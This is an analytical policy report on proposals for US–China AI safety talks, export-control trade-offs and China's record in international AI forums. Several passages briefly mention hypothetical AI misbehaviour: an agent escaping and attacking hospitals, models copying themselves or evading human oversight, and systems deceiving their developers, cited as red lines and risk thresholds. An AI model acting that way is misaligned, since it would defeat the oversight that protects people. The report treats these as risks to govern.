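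The nuclear comparison has weaknesses, some of which Mallaby acknowledges. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, told him that a bomb looks different from a civilian reactor, whereas harmful and legitimate uses of AI are much harder to tell apart. The same model can find a software flaw for an engineer to fix or a thief to exploit. *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (Su and Jia, 2025), by two scholars at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, argues more broadly that the nuclear analogy hides differences in how the technologies work and cause harm, and that a Cold War frame leaves out every country except the two rivals.

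Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, draws a less hopeful lesson from the same history in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He notes that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing substantive until the Cuban Missile Crisis. Within nine months of it, they had signed a hotline agreement and a partial ban on nuclear tests. China's leaders have never been through such a crisis. The Cold War shows that distrustful governments can reach agreements, but perhaps only after a crisis has frightened them.

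### American designs for talks

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, has the most detailed plan for an institution. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body based on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which the two countries' armed forces meet to discuss safety at sea. The two sides would use the new body to agree on definitions of AI risks and incidents, exchange information routinely, set up procedures for notifying each other of incidents, and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists, and the two governments would introduce the parts in phases.

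*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Elmgren and Koh, explains why IAPS thinks existing hotlines are inadequate. Calls on the Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries require 48 hours' notice, and the people at either end of these lines lack the expertise to judge what an AI system has done. Calls can also go unanswered for political reasons, as happened on the Beijing–Washington hotline after the United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a mid-air collision near Hainan in 2001.

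Elmgren and Koh's proposed channel would carry only technical facts about urgent incidents, such as a malfunction that endangers lives or the theft of a powerful model's weights. Neither side would use it to assign blame or exchange intelligence, and other channels would handle clearly hostile acts by a state. Participation would be voluntary, and staff would use the channel between emergencies to keep it working. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because military contacts are often the first to suffer in a political dispute. One possible arrangement pairs the State Department and CAISI with China's foreign ministry and its internet regulator.

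The maritime agreement is a mixed precedent, since Beijing cancelled meetings under it when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. A civilian channel might survive a similar dispute, but nothing in its design guarantees that anyone would answer. Gilad Abiri argues in the Chinese business outlet Caixin that incident notices help only after something has gone wrong, and that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, 2026).

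The Brookings proposal is about that earlier stage. MacCarthy and Schonander want officials and experts to compare how they test models and reduce the dangers they find. The exchange would include red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Neither government would offer or ask for concessions. MacCarthy and Schonander do not want the talks to aim at shared norms, although they think red lines might come later, after some trust has returned.

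Their model is the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In their account, each leader already favoured that policy, so the two sides only had to negotiate when and where to announce it. They would also match the expertise of the delegations, because in Geneva in 2024 American technical experts faced Chinese diplomats. The talks would exclude export controls, Chinese access to American models, and pressure on China to restrict open-source AI. The two sides could still work on making open models more secure, a problem neither has solved.

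Carnegie's Sheehan calls a similar approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would act on AI safety for its own reasons, whatever the other did, and talks would help both do so more effectively. The talks would aim to give each side confidence that the other understands a risk, which doesn't require trusting its intentions. If Chinese officials say they take a danger seriously, American experts can ask how they test for it, and the answers will often show whether anyone has done serious work. Sheehan thinks the United States could also learn from how China registers and tests models, without copying its information controls.

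Singer (2026) proposes a narrower agenda for US-China talks in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, also published by Carnegie. The talks would cover only extreme risks, starting with how to test for them. The two sides might compare how they organise red teams, for example, but would not reveal the prompts they use to extract sensitive data or any specialised biological knowledge in their models. Singer would involve the companies that build frontier models, partly to prevent officials from accidentally giving away something valuable.

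### What Chinese scholars propose

Xiao considers three categories of risk from the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review led by Yoshua Bengio, and sees misuse by non-state actors as the most promising for early cooperation. The two governments could agree on which kinds of critical infrastructure deserve protection and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. For malfunctions, Xiao suggests a technical working group on testing, incident reporting and responsible release. Systemic risks, such as harm to children and lost jobs, may be the least politically sensitive category and therefore an easy place to show goodwill.

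Xiao would begin crisis communication with named contacts in the relevant agencies rather than a full hotline, because neither government has enough expertise yet. She wants both sides to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting, and to let researchers take part without risking their future travel. She also criticizes Washington for seeking talks about shared risks while treating China's frontier AI as a strategic threat, and Beijing for seeking technical engagement without publishing its own agenda.

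In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun Chenghao (2026), also at Tsinghua, proposes widening and deepening the nuclear understanding. To widen it, Sun suggests persuading Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle, taking it to the UN, and perhaps extending it to other strategic weapons. To deepen it, Sun suggests dividing nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into steps, finding where AI adds danger, and agreeing on red lines. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic. Other topics on Sun's long list, including employment, climate and peacekeeping, are much less sensitive.

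McGuire doubts that limits on military AI could extend far beyond nuclear weapons. He calls nuclear weapons "likely a class of one" because he sees no other military capability in which both governments would willingly give up the advantages of AI. Sun partly anticipates this objection by leaving the choice of other weapons to unofficial talks.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University is clearest about what China would refuse. *Shared safety responsibility* (Cai, 2026) bases cooperation on three principles. Reciprocity means the two sides exchange methods as equals, so China would not treat American test results as an international standard or allow intrusive audits of model weights, training data or core engineering. Boundaries limit the talks to dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, so that security does not become an excuse for restricting open-source models or scientific exchange.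 Openness means the UN and the Global South have a part in making the rules.

Cai also argues that the harder each country tries to secure itself through a technological lead, the less secure both may become. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao argues that talk of a race shapes how officials, companies and the public in both countries understand the whole relationship.

The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank with ties to China's Ministry of State Security, discusses AI as part of a larger argument about coexistence. CICIR's *The Great Changes in the World* (2026) describes US–China relations as a "strategic stalemate" and warns that changes in the international order have often come through war. According to Concordia AI's summary in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, its passage on AI argues that loss of control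 could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises, and that only China and the United States can lead the world towards effective governance. That argument is hard to reconcile with Cai's objection to a "closed club", and Sun denies that cooperation would create a "G2".

CICIR staff see a case for cooperation in recent advances, but one of them, Li (2026), argues in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* that Mythos, and the power it concentrates in a few technology companies, may also intensify geopolitical competition.

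### Where the designs agree and differ

| Proposal | What the two sides would do | Where they would start | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godek and Elmgren (IAPS) | Notify each other of incidents and review them in a standing body | Shared definitions and routine exchanges | Enforceable commitments and blame, in the IAPS plan for the incident channel |
| MacCarthy and Schonander (Brookings) | Compare methods of testing and reducing risk | Cyber threats, weapons and reliability | Bargaining, chips, model access and limits on open source |
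| Sheehan and Singer (Carnegie) | Improve safety separately, with regular exchanges | Tests for extreme risks | Trading chips for safety; sharing dangerous know-how |
| Xiao | Cooperate issue by issue, with emergency contacts | Misuse by non-state actors | New sanctions just before talks |
| Sun | Extend the nuclear understanding and add detail | Human control of nuclear weapons | A total ban on AI in nuclear command |
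| Cai | Exchange methods as equals and set up crisis channels | High-risk uses of AI | Intrusive audits and one-sided standards |

The six proposals overlap substantially. All would have experts discuss specific dangers before anyone attempted a treaty, and most cover misuse by criminals or terrorists and include some way of reporting incidents. An American official could accept most of Xiao's list for malfunctions as written.

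The American and Chinese scholars disagree more about chip restrictions and how much the talks should cover. Brookings and Carnegie treat chips as a separate issue that negotiators can leave out of the talks. Xiao thinks the restrictions affect the talks even if officials discuss them elsewhere, so she wants a pause on new ones beforehand. The Chinese scholars also want a much broader agenda that includes jobs and help for developing countries. This would give both sides some easy successes, but it could take up meeting time that the Americans want to spend on biological weapons or loss of control over AI.

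Cai's refusal of audits doesn't conflict with the current American designs, because none of them includes inspections. The refusal would matter if the talks moved from exchanging methods to limiting what companies may build, because each side would then need evidence beyond the other's word.

For *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel polled seven former US officials who had taken part in government dialogues with China and six people working in AI safety or Track 2 talks. They rated 12 topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility and for value. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials thought only two topics had a better than even chance of a productive dialogue, nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about nearly every topic.

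Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, found most of the 13 participants through professional connections, and the sample is too small for precise conclusions. The topics that ranked highest for feasibility and value combined were AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction, biosecurity controls on models, non-state actors and nuclear risk. The American and Chinese designs overlap on nearly the same topics.

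### Distrust and the theft of technology

After the May 2026 summit, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, told Semafor that he was "not sure that China is a trustworthy partner" and that talks would probably involve intellectual property theft. The disagreement does not follow party lines. Andy Kim, another Democrat, was open to talks if he could see the details, and James Lankford, a Republican, supported talks.

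The technical version of Blumenthal's worry is that safety research can also make models more useful. Someone who learns how to test whether a model can design a pathogen learns something about how to build a model that can. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) also warns that help from American experts might make a Chinese military system slightly safer but still unreliable, and so encourage commanders to deploy it when they otherwise wouldn't have. RAND accepts that China's researchers would probably discover most of the same methods eventually, but thinks even a few months' lead could matter.

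Sheehan replies that the gain in safety should be compared with the gain in capability. If a technique made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, the United States should probably want even its adversaries to use it. The rule is sensible, but nobody can measure either gain that precisely, and the kind of capability matters as much as the amount. A 2% improvement in writing emails is harmless, but a small improvement in designing viruses might not be. Where the balance is uncertain, Sheehan would discuss general approaches to testing but not technical details. RAND also considers non-technical subjects less risky.

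The Center for American Progress would go further and have both countries publish their latest research on alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend, and on keeping models under control. Some American research would be worth publishing even if China shared nothing in return, because Chinese developers could build it into open-weight models that people use around the world. The center still wants American laboratories to guard the rest of their technology closely.

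Theft is a weaker objection to an incident channel, because a country can report that an AI agent has escaped and is attacking hospitals without revealing how to build the agent. McGuire's own examples of Chinese efforts to obtain American technology are chip smuggling and the distillation of American models. Both already happen without safety talks, so cancelling the talks would not stop them.

### "Chips for safety"

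Opponents also fear that China would use safety talks to win relief from US export controls. In a "chips for safety" deal, Washington would let Chinese companies buy more advanced chips in exchange for Beijing's promise of stronger safety measures. McGuire believes Beijing sees safety talks mainly as a way to get technology it needs to catch up, and cites the Chinese delegation's complaints about export controls in 2024. If that is right, merely agreeing to talk gives China an opportunity to ask for looser export controls.

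Singer and Sheehan also reject trading chips for Chinese promises on AI safety. Sheehan argues that making advanced AI safe takes sustained effort, which a government is unlikely to make if it regards safety as a half-hearted concession to a rival. Another problem is that China could keep the chips if its promises later lapsed. Sheehan advises walking away if chips are all that Chinese officials want to discuss.

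Mallaby is the best-known defender of trading looser chip controls for an AI safety agreement with China. He supported the controls in 2023 but changed his mind after they failed to stop China from building powerful AI. He would not give them up without something in return, but he thinks loosening them would be "a trade worth considering" if both governments agreed to review powerful models before release and keep the most dangerous ones from becoming open-weight. McGuire told him that the controls will matter more over time, as the best models need ever more computing power.

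Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) raises the separate problem that allies such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan plan their industries around American chip policy and need it to be stable. President Trump scrapped Biden's main rule on chip exports in May 2025 and later relaxed controls on some advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200. Washington would find it hard to get anything from China in return for loosening controls when it has been loosening them anyway.

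Elmgren and Koh argue that if a shared fear makes both governments feel they need an incident channel about equally, neither can make it conditional on other demands, so no trade is necessary. As signs that the two governments' views are converging, they cite Washington's reaction to Mythos and China's decision to list AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics in its 2025 national emergency plan.

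### Slowing the leader

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected an AI pause in September 2026, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Even an equal pause might favor the follower, which can use the time to copy what the leader has already shown to be possible.

Some people argue for keeping the US lead over China on safety grounds. According to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, Anthropic argued in a May 2026 policy memo that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would release products faster and test them less. Governments might also hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones, so it benefits from the policy it recommends, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. A company with a comfortable lead over Chinese rivals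 has room to delay a release, though it may not do so if its closest rival is in the same city.

McGuire bases a strategy he calls "maximum pressure" on this idea. In May, he estimated that China was eight months behind the United States and that tighter export controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. He also estimated that China would produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. He argues that a wide and growing gap would make Beijing want an agreement that put even modest limits on American AI, and that Beijing would keep to it for fear that superior American models would detect cheating. Until then, he would hold only a narrow dialogue on safety.

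One of the plan's own premises suggests that it could backfire. McGuire says that fear of falling further behind is the main driver of China's current AI priorities. Widening the gap would increase that fear, and Beijing might respond by racing harder and testing less. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA Group, quoted by Domino Theory, thinks a strategy that publicly blames Chinese progress on theft and loopholes will make technical safety talks harder.

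The objection about slowing down barely applies to the Brookings, Carnegie and IAPS designs, because none of them would require an American company to delay anything. It does apply to the Center for American Progress' proposal that the two governments discuss how to "pace the frontier", or moderate the speed of AI development. The Center replies that Bessent's reasoning depends on China refusing, and that Washington should ask China before assuming it would refuse. The Center would start by having Washington brief Chinese officials on the Hugging Face incident and try to agree with them on what counts as a "genuine security threat" serious enough to justify slowing down.

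### Safety as containment

Many people in China fear the opposite, that "safety" is a pretext for holding their country back. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Chinese officials "naturally" see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Thorbecke reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned before the September 2026 talks that they could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise.

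They have evidence for this. An August 2026 article from Fudan University describes American pressure under three administrations, from the blacklisting of Huawei to reports that Trump's officials had considered banning large Chinese models outright. Anthropic shared Mythos with about 150 organisations, none of them Chinese, to help them strengthen their defences. McGuire, a respected American expert, also wrote an article recommending safety talks together with a campaign to keep China as far behind as possible.

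The worry is hardest to answer for open-weight models. Mallaby wants both countries to stop releasing the weights of the most dangerous models, which would improve safety. But China has built its international AI strategy on open models, so the rule would hurt China much more than the United States. MacCarthy and Schonander leave the subject out because they expect Beijing to see pressure to restrict open models as a hidden attack on its competitiveness.

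A CCTV post in the weeks before the September talks set two conditions that could help separate safety measures from attempts to contain China. The two sides should distinguish real security threats from ordinary technological competition, and Washington should show that any rules apply equally to American companies. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has already gone a long way towards meeting the second condition. In 2026, Washington temporarily forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, while leaving Chinese open-weight models out of its voluntary testing framework. The point is fair, but the order against Anthropic was itself an export control meant to keep the models from foreigners, so Beijing could see it as further containment.

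The Chinese worry that American proposals are a form of containment would be easier to test if Beijing said which restrictions it would accept. *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), from Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, distinguishes Americans who want to combine talks with pressure from pragmatists who want to manage specific risks. So at least some Chinese analysts do not see all American proposals as containment. Cai's boundaries are also a partial answer, because she lists loss of control and AI in nuclear command among the subjects China could discuss.

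### The questions of fact

Some of this disagreement is about how much risk to accept, and evidence won't settle it. But both sides also rely on claims about what China does:

- **Conduct in forums led by others.** McGuire expects bad faith from Beijing, while Singer sees growing Chinese investment in safety. China's behaviour where another government sets the agenda is a good test, because joining in brings less prestige and less control.
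- **The substance of its offers.** Kimmel reports a suspicion among hawks that a government may want talks mainly to look like a "responsible power". China's promises of training, technology and institutions to other countries are worth more as evidence if it has delivered them.
- **Practice at home.** Safety in parallel works only if each country acts on its own. If Chinese companies rarely test for severe risks, their government has less to share and less standing to ask others for caution.
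- **Whether an agreement can be kept.** McGuire says that any agreement limiting China's AI would be impossible to verify and that China would be unlikely to abide by it. The more modest designs avoid the problem by asking for no binding limits, but a pause or a ban on releasing dangerous weights could not.

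## Does China cooperate in forums it does not lead?

China has joined most civilian AI texts drafted by other governments but stayed out of most military ones. The United States used to join nearly all of both kinds, but since President Trump returned to office in January 2025, it has turned down more of them than China has.

| Text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| **Civilian AI** | | |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
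| UN resolution on trustworthy AI, March 2024 | Co-sponsored | Led |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Attended but did not join | Joined |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Signed | Refused |
| UN resolution 79/325, August 2025 | Joined consensus | Joined consensus |
| UN vote on the scientific panel's members, February 2026 | For | Against |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
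| **Military AI** | | |
| The Hague "Call to Action", 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul "Blueprint for Action", 2024 | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2024 | Abstained | For |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2025 | Abstained | Against |
| UN resolution on military AI, December 2025 | Neither opposed nor abstained | Against |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | Abstained | Against |
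| A Coruña "Pathways to Action", February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

None of these texts is legally binding, so a government can sign one easily, and its signature is weak evidence of cooperation. Refusals are usually more informative, because a government that turns down a non-binding text probably dislikes something in it or distrusts the people who wrote it.

China has come to look more cooperative relative to the United States mainly because American policy changed. China abstained on the autonomous weapons resolution in both 2024 and 2025, while the United States voted for it in 2024 and against it in 2025.

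### The AI summits

Britain invited China to the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park despite objections from some British politicians, including the former prime minister Liz Truss. China, 27 other countries and the EU endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. The declaration says that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and that the companies building them have a particularly strong responsibility to test them. It also names "unintended issues of control" as a source of danger. Xi's first known mention of losing control of AI came more than two and a half years later, in July 2026.

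The declaration required few concessions from China. Each country could classify risks according to its "national circumstances", wording close to that of China's own position paper a year earlier. The signatories also welcomed help for developing countries. Their two practical aims were to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop safety policies in each country, with cooperation "as appropriate".

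At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they would work out the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks become severe. The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) gave two examples of what might count: a model that could meaningfully help non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons, and a model that could evade human oversight, for instance by copying itself without permission. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit nine months later.

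China attended the Seoul summit's ministerial meetings but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, only Brazil, China and Ireland are missing from the agreement's list. Beijing's reason is unclear, but two explanations are plausible.

The first possible reason China did not sign at Seoul is the group of countries it would have joined. The Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) records that ten countries and the EU had signed a separate leaders' declaration a day earlier. China was not among them, and its diplomats often criticize "small circles". Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło found that Chinese speeches treat the UN as the only legitimate place to make rules for AI. Yet China signed at Bletchley and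 Paris, which were not UN meetings either, so the venue alone cannot explain its decision at Seoul.

The other explanation is that China held back because of what the Seoul ministers agreed to. They accepted a growing role in promoting "credible external evaluations" of dangerous models built in their own countries. They also planned to share evaluation data and write testing guidelines through their AI safety institutes, and China had no such national institute at the time. This explanation, though still a guess, fits the record better, since Seoul had the most specific commitments of the four summits and was the only one where China held back.

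The Chinese company Zhipu went further than its government at the same summit, where it was one of 16 AI developers that made voluntary safety commitments. China Daily (2024) described the group as including firms from China, the United States, the Middle East and Europe.

At the Paris summit in February 2025, the positions were reversed. China signed the final statement, while the United States and Britain refused. *Around 60 parties sign statement on AI at Paris summit* (2025), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, reports that the signatories endorsed an "open, multi-stakeholder and inclusive approach" to make AI "human rights-based". Neither phrase fits the usual position of Beijing, which has spent years defending state-led control of the internet against the multistakeholder model. But the statement included no way to hold signatories to this language.

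Washington and London had different objections. Vice President JD Vance warned against "excessive regulation" at the summit, the German broadcaster DW (2025) reported. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes a British spokesperson who said the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance". Britain also thought the statement avoided hard questions about national security. If the British were right, China's signature in Paris is little evidence of its willingness to accept demanding safety rules.

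The ministers who had signed in Seoul also made little progress. The Paris statement contained no thresholds for severe risk. The United States had supported such thresholds under President Biden, but by then it had a new government that wanted fewer rules.

China and the United States both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration in February 2026. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed it, and that the text contains no concrete commitments, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capabilities. Russia also signed, according to ThePrint (2026). Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* lists respect for national sovereignty among the principles, which Beijing would have welcomed in a document from another country's summit. Fortune's *India's AI Impact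 Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that many participants had hoped for a way for middle powers to shape AI, and that some left with mixed feelings.

### Civilian AI at the United Nations

In March 2024 the United States led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, about using safe and trustworthy systems for sustainable development. The Assembly adopted it without a vote, and China was among more than 120 co-sponsors. In July the United States in turn co-sponsored China's resolution on capacity-building. The World Internet Conference's report on AI safety, which otherwise criticizes American technology policy, lists both resolutions as progress.

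China also joined the consensus in August 2025 on resolution 79/325, which created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. The United States let the resolution pass too, but a month later the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected international efforts to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". In February 2026 the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's 40 members, with China in favour and the United States and Paraguay against.

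These votes are weaker evidence of cooperation than they look, because Beijing already wanted the UN-centred process it was supporting. It still took a small risk, since the panel is as free to describe dangers in Chinese models as in American ones.

China's conduct at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, is harder to assess because governments met mainly to exchange views and had no negotiated text to accept or reject. Xiao, who was in Geneva that month for related meetings, worried afterwards that countries were writing incompatible rules that would duplicate costs for companies. She argued that global governance cannot succeed if every country writes its own rules. She was making a case for compromise, but as an academic rather than a diplomat. The second Dialogue will be a better test because governments will try to agree on priorities. China could support a priority that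 would be inconvenient at home, such as independent testing of frontier models, or use the consensus rule to block it.

### Scientists and safety institutes

Chinese experts have taken part in the main international reviews of AI risk from the beginning. The governments at Bletchley backed what became the *International AI Safety Report*, led by Yoshua Bengio. For the first full edition, in January 2025, 30 countries nominated experts to an advisory panel, and China nominated Zeng Yi. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, computer scientists at Tsinghua University, were among the senior advisers. China continued to back the report for its second edition in February 2026, but the United States declined to.

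The panel members commented on the report but did not have to endorse every finding, and their governments made no commitments. China's participation does mean that its officials have had access to the same summary of the evidence as their Western counterparts, so they would find it difficult to claim they had not been warned.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are more revealing because the participants sign specific recommendations. These are Track 2 meetings, mostly between senior Chinese and Western scientists. In Beijing in March 2024, Yao, Zhang, Bengio and others agreed on red lines for AI. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Others covered autonomous cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, and systems that deceive their developers. At a later meeting in Venice, participants called on governments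 to prepare jointly for AI emergencies.

Two months after the Beijing meeting, the Seoul ministers described almost the same danger: models replicating themselves "without explicit human approval or permission". The Chinese government did not join them, but probably not for lack of Chinese experts who took the risk seriously. Because the state did not follow its scientists, Western governments should be careful about treating a Track 2 statement as evidence of what Beijing will sign.

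China's position is weaker in the international network of AI safety institutes. The United States convened the network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Members included Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. A few months later, Chinese institutions presented a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which links existing universities, laboratories and state research bodies.

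The network's founding members chose whom to include, so it would be unfair to count China's absence as a refusal. But it remains unclear whether China would take part in the members' joint tests of models, which require them to share methods and compare results. No summit declaration has required China to do that. Inviting China to one low-risk exercise, such as testing how well models follow safety rules in several languages, would reveal more about Beijing's attitude than another declaration.

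### France, the EU, Russia and India

China's AI agreements with individual governments vary with the partner. When Xi visited Paris in May 2024, he and President Emmanuel Macron issued a joint declaration on AI, promising to promote safe and trustworthy systems and address the risks. Each side invited the other to its next AI conference. China attended the Paris conference the following February and signed its statement, so at least that part of the declaration had a result. The two governments set no safety standard or deadline.

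Ten days after the Paris visit, Xi received President Vladimir Putin in Beijing. Their joint statement also covered AI, but it focused on American restrictions rather than the shared risks China had discussed with France. China and Russia agreed to hold regular consultations on AI and open-source technology, and opposed countries that use technological monopolies or coercive measures to block others' AI development. Russia also welcomed the 2023 Initiative. The French and Russian texts don't contradict each other, but French officials might wonder which concern China would put first if the two conflicted.

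China and the EU discussed AI in September 2023 at their High-Level Digital Dialogue. Officials use the dialogue to explain their regulations to each other, and it does not oblige either side to change them. Britain's most important step was inviting China to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

India and China have dealt with each other on AI mainly through larger groups. In July 2025, BRICS leaders meeting in Rio de Janeiro issued a statement that put the UN at the centre of AI governance. Brazil was the host, so this was another text that China accepted without being in charge, though it was close to China's own position. On military AI, both India and China abstained in a 2024 vote on autonomous weapons, and neither endorsed the 2026 text from A Coruña.

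### The conferences on military AI

China has endorsed only the first of three outcome documents from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series that the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. The United States and more than 50 other countries also endorsed the first document. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, more than 60 countries endorsed a "Blueprint for Action", including the United States but not China. Neither China nor the United States endorsed the third document, from A Coruña in Spain in February 2026. These figures come from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore.

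Of the 85 states that attended in A Coruña, 40 had endorsed the text when RSIS published its commentary. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45. The list includes three nuclear-armed states, Britain, France and Pakistan, so having nuclear weapons does not keep a country from endorsing the text.

The text was also milder than an expert commission had recommended. The commission had called for a legally binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a network of experts. The text included none of these. China and the United States both declined it even without the binding agreement, the proposal most likely to bother a nuclear power.

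Most explanations for the poor result concern countries other than China. According to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), several attendees and delegates blamed tension between Washington and its European allies, which made some governments hesitant to sign joint agreements. That tension may explain why some European governments hesitated, but it hardly explains why China didn't sign. It also doesn't explain why China stayed out in 2024, when transatlantic relations were much better.

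### Autonomous weapons and nuclear command

Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision about each one. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution calling for more talks about them. China was one of 15 states that abstained, according to the voting record in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). A state that votes in favour can still have resisted more than one that abstains. The United States voted for the resolution, but only after helping to weaken the text. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) reports that the resolution did not start treaty negotiations because a few states, "notably the United States", vigorously opposed them.

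A year later the Assembly asked states to finish a set of elements for an agreement, "with a view to future negotiations". The vote was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). China abstained again, and the United States and Russia voted against.

China says it supports a ban on some autonomous weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. In papers for the UN talks, it has described an unacceptable weapon as one with five features:

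- It is lethal.
- It operates with no human involvement throughout its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills indiscriminately.
- It can learn and expand its abilities beyond what humans expect.

A drone that picks its own targets would fall outside this definition if an officer could recall it. Few armies would want a weapon that met all five conditions, since it would be as dangerous to their own soldiers as to the enemy. China could therefore support a ban in principle and still build almost anything its military might want. Its abstentions fit that position, because a broader treaty would take away much of this freedom.

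China has been more open to general discussion of military AI. In December 2025, 167 states voted for a resolution that set up three days of informal talks in Geneva. Five states opposed it and five abstained; China did neither. The United States, which had backed a similar resolution in 2024, voted against this one. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the American delegation feared "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over AI.

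The vote on AI in nuclear command was more awkward for Beijing. The Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand that humans keep control and oversight of the systems that command nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. The United States, Russia, Britain and France were among the nine opponents. China was not, but RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China must have abstained.

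Beijing's abstention fits Xi's 2024 understanding with Biden better than it fits the white paper's call six months later for human control of weapon systems "at all times". The understanding covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas nuclear command also includes early-warning sensors, communications and the software leaders use to judge whether an attack is under way. A government could promise that a person will always give the order and still want freedom to automate much of the system that informs that person. If this is Beijing's reasoning, its understanding with Washington covers less than the phrase "human control" suggests.

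The most recent test was a November 2026 conference in Geneva of the countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. A clear majority wanted to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that over the last days the proposed "protocol" became a "framework protocol" and eventually just "an instrument". Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", so the drafters replaced it with "elaborate".

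The conference ended with an agreement to keep talking for two more years. Activists criticised Russia and the United States in particular, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Løvold also blames those two and does not mention China. This may mean China was willing to go along with the majority, but much of the bargaining took place behind closed doors. And because the convention works by consensus and Russia was already objecting, any other government that disliked the proposal could stay silent and still get the result it wanted.

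## What China has offered other countries, and what it has delivered

China has offered developing countries practical help, such as training courses and flood-warning systems. It is easier to check whether these were delivered than to assess China's part in forums run by other governments, where it mostly decides whether to sign a text. By December 2026, Chinese companies had released models that developers in Africa and Asia were building on, and the government had held seminars and set up joint centres. China made its larger promises in July 2026, and they run until 2031. WAICO, its most ambitious project, has a founding agreement and 38 signatories but is not yet fully operating.

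### A UN resolution, a group of friends and two centres

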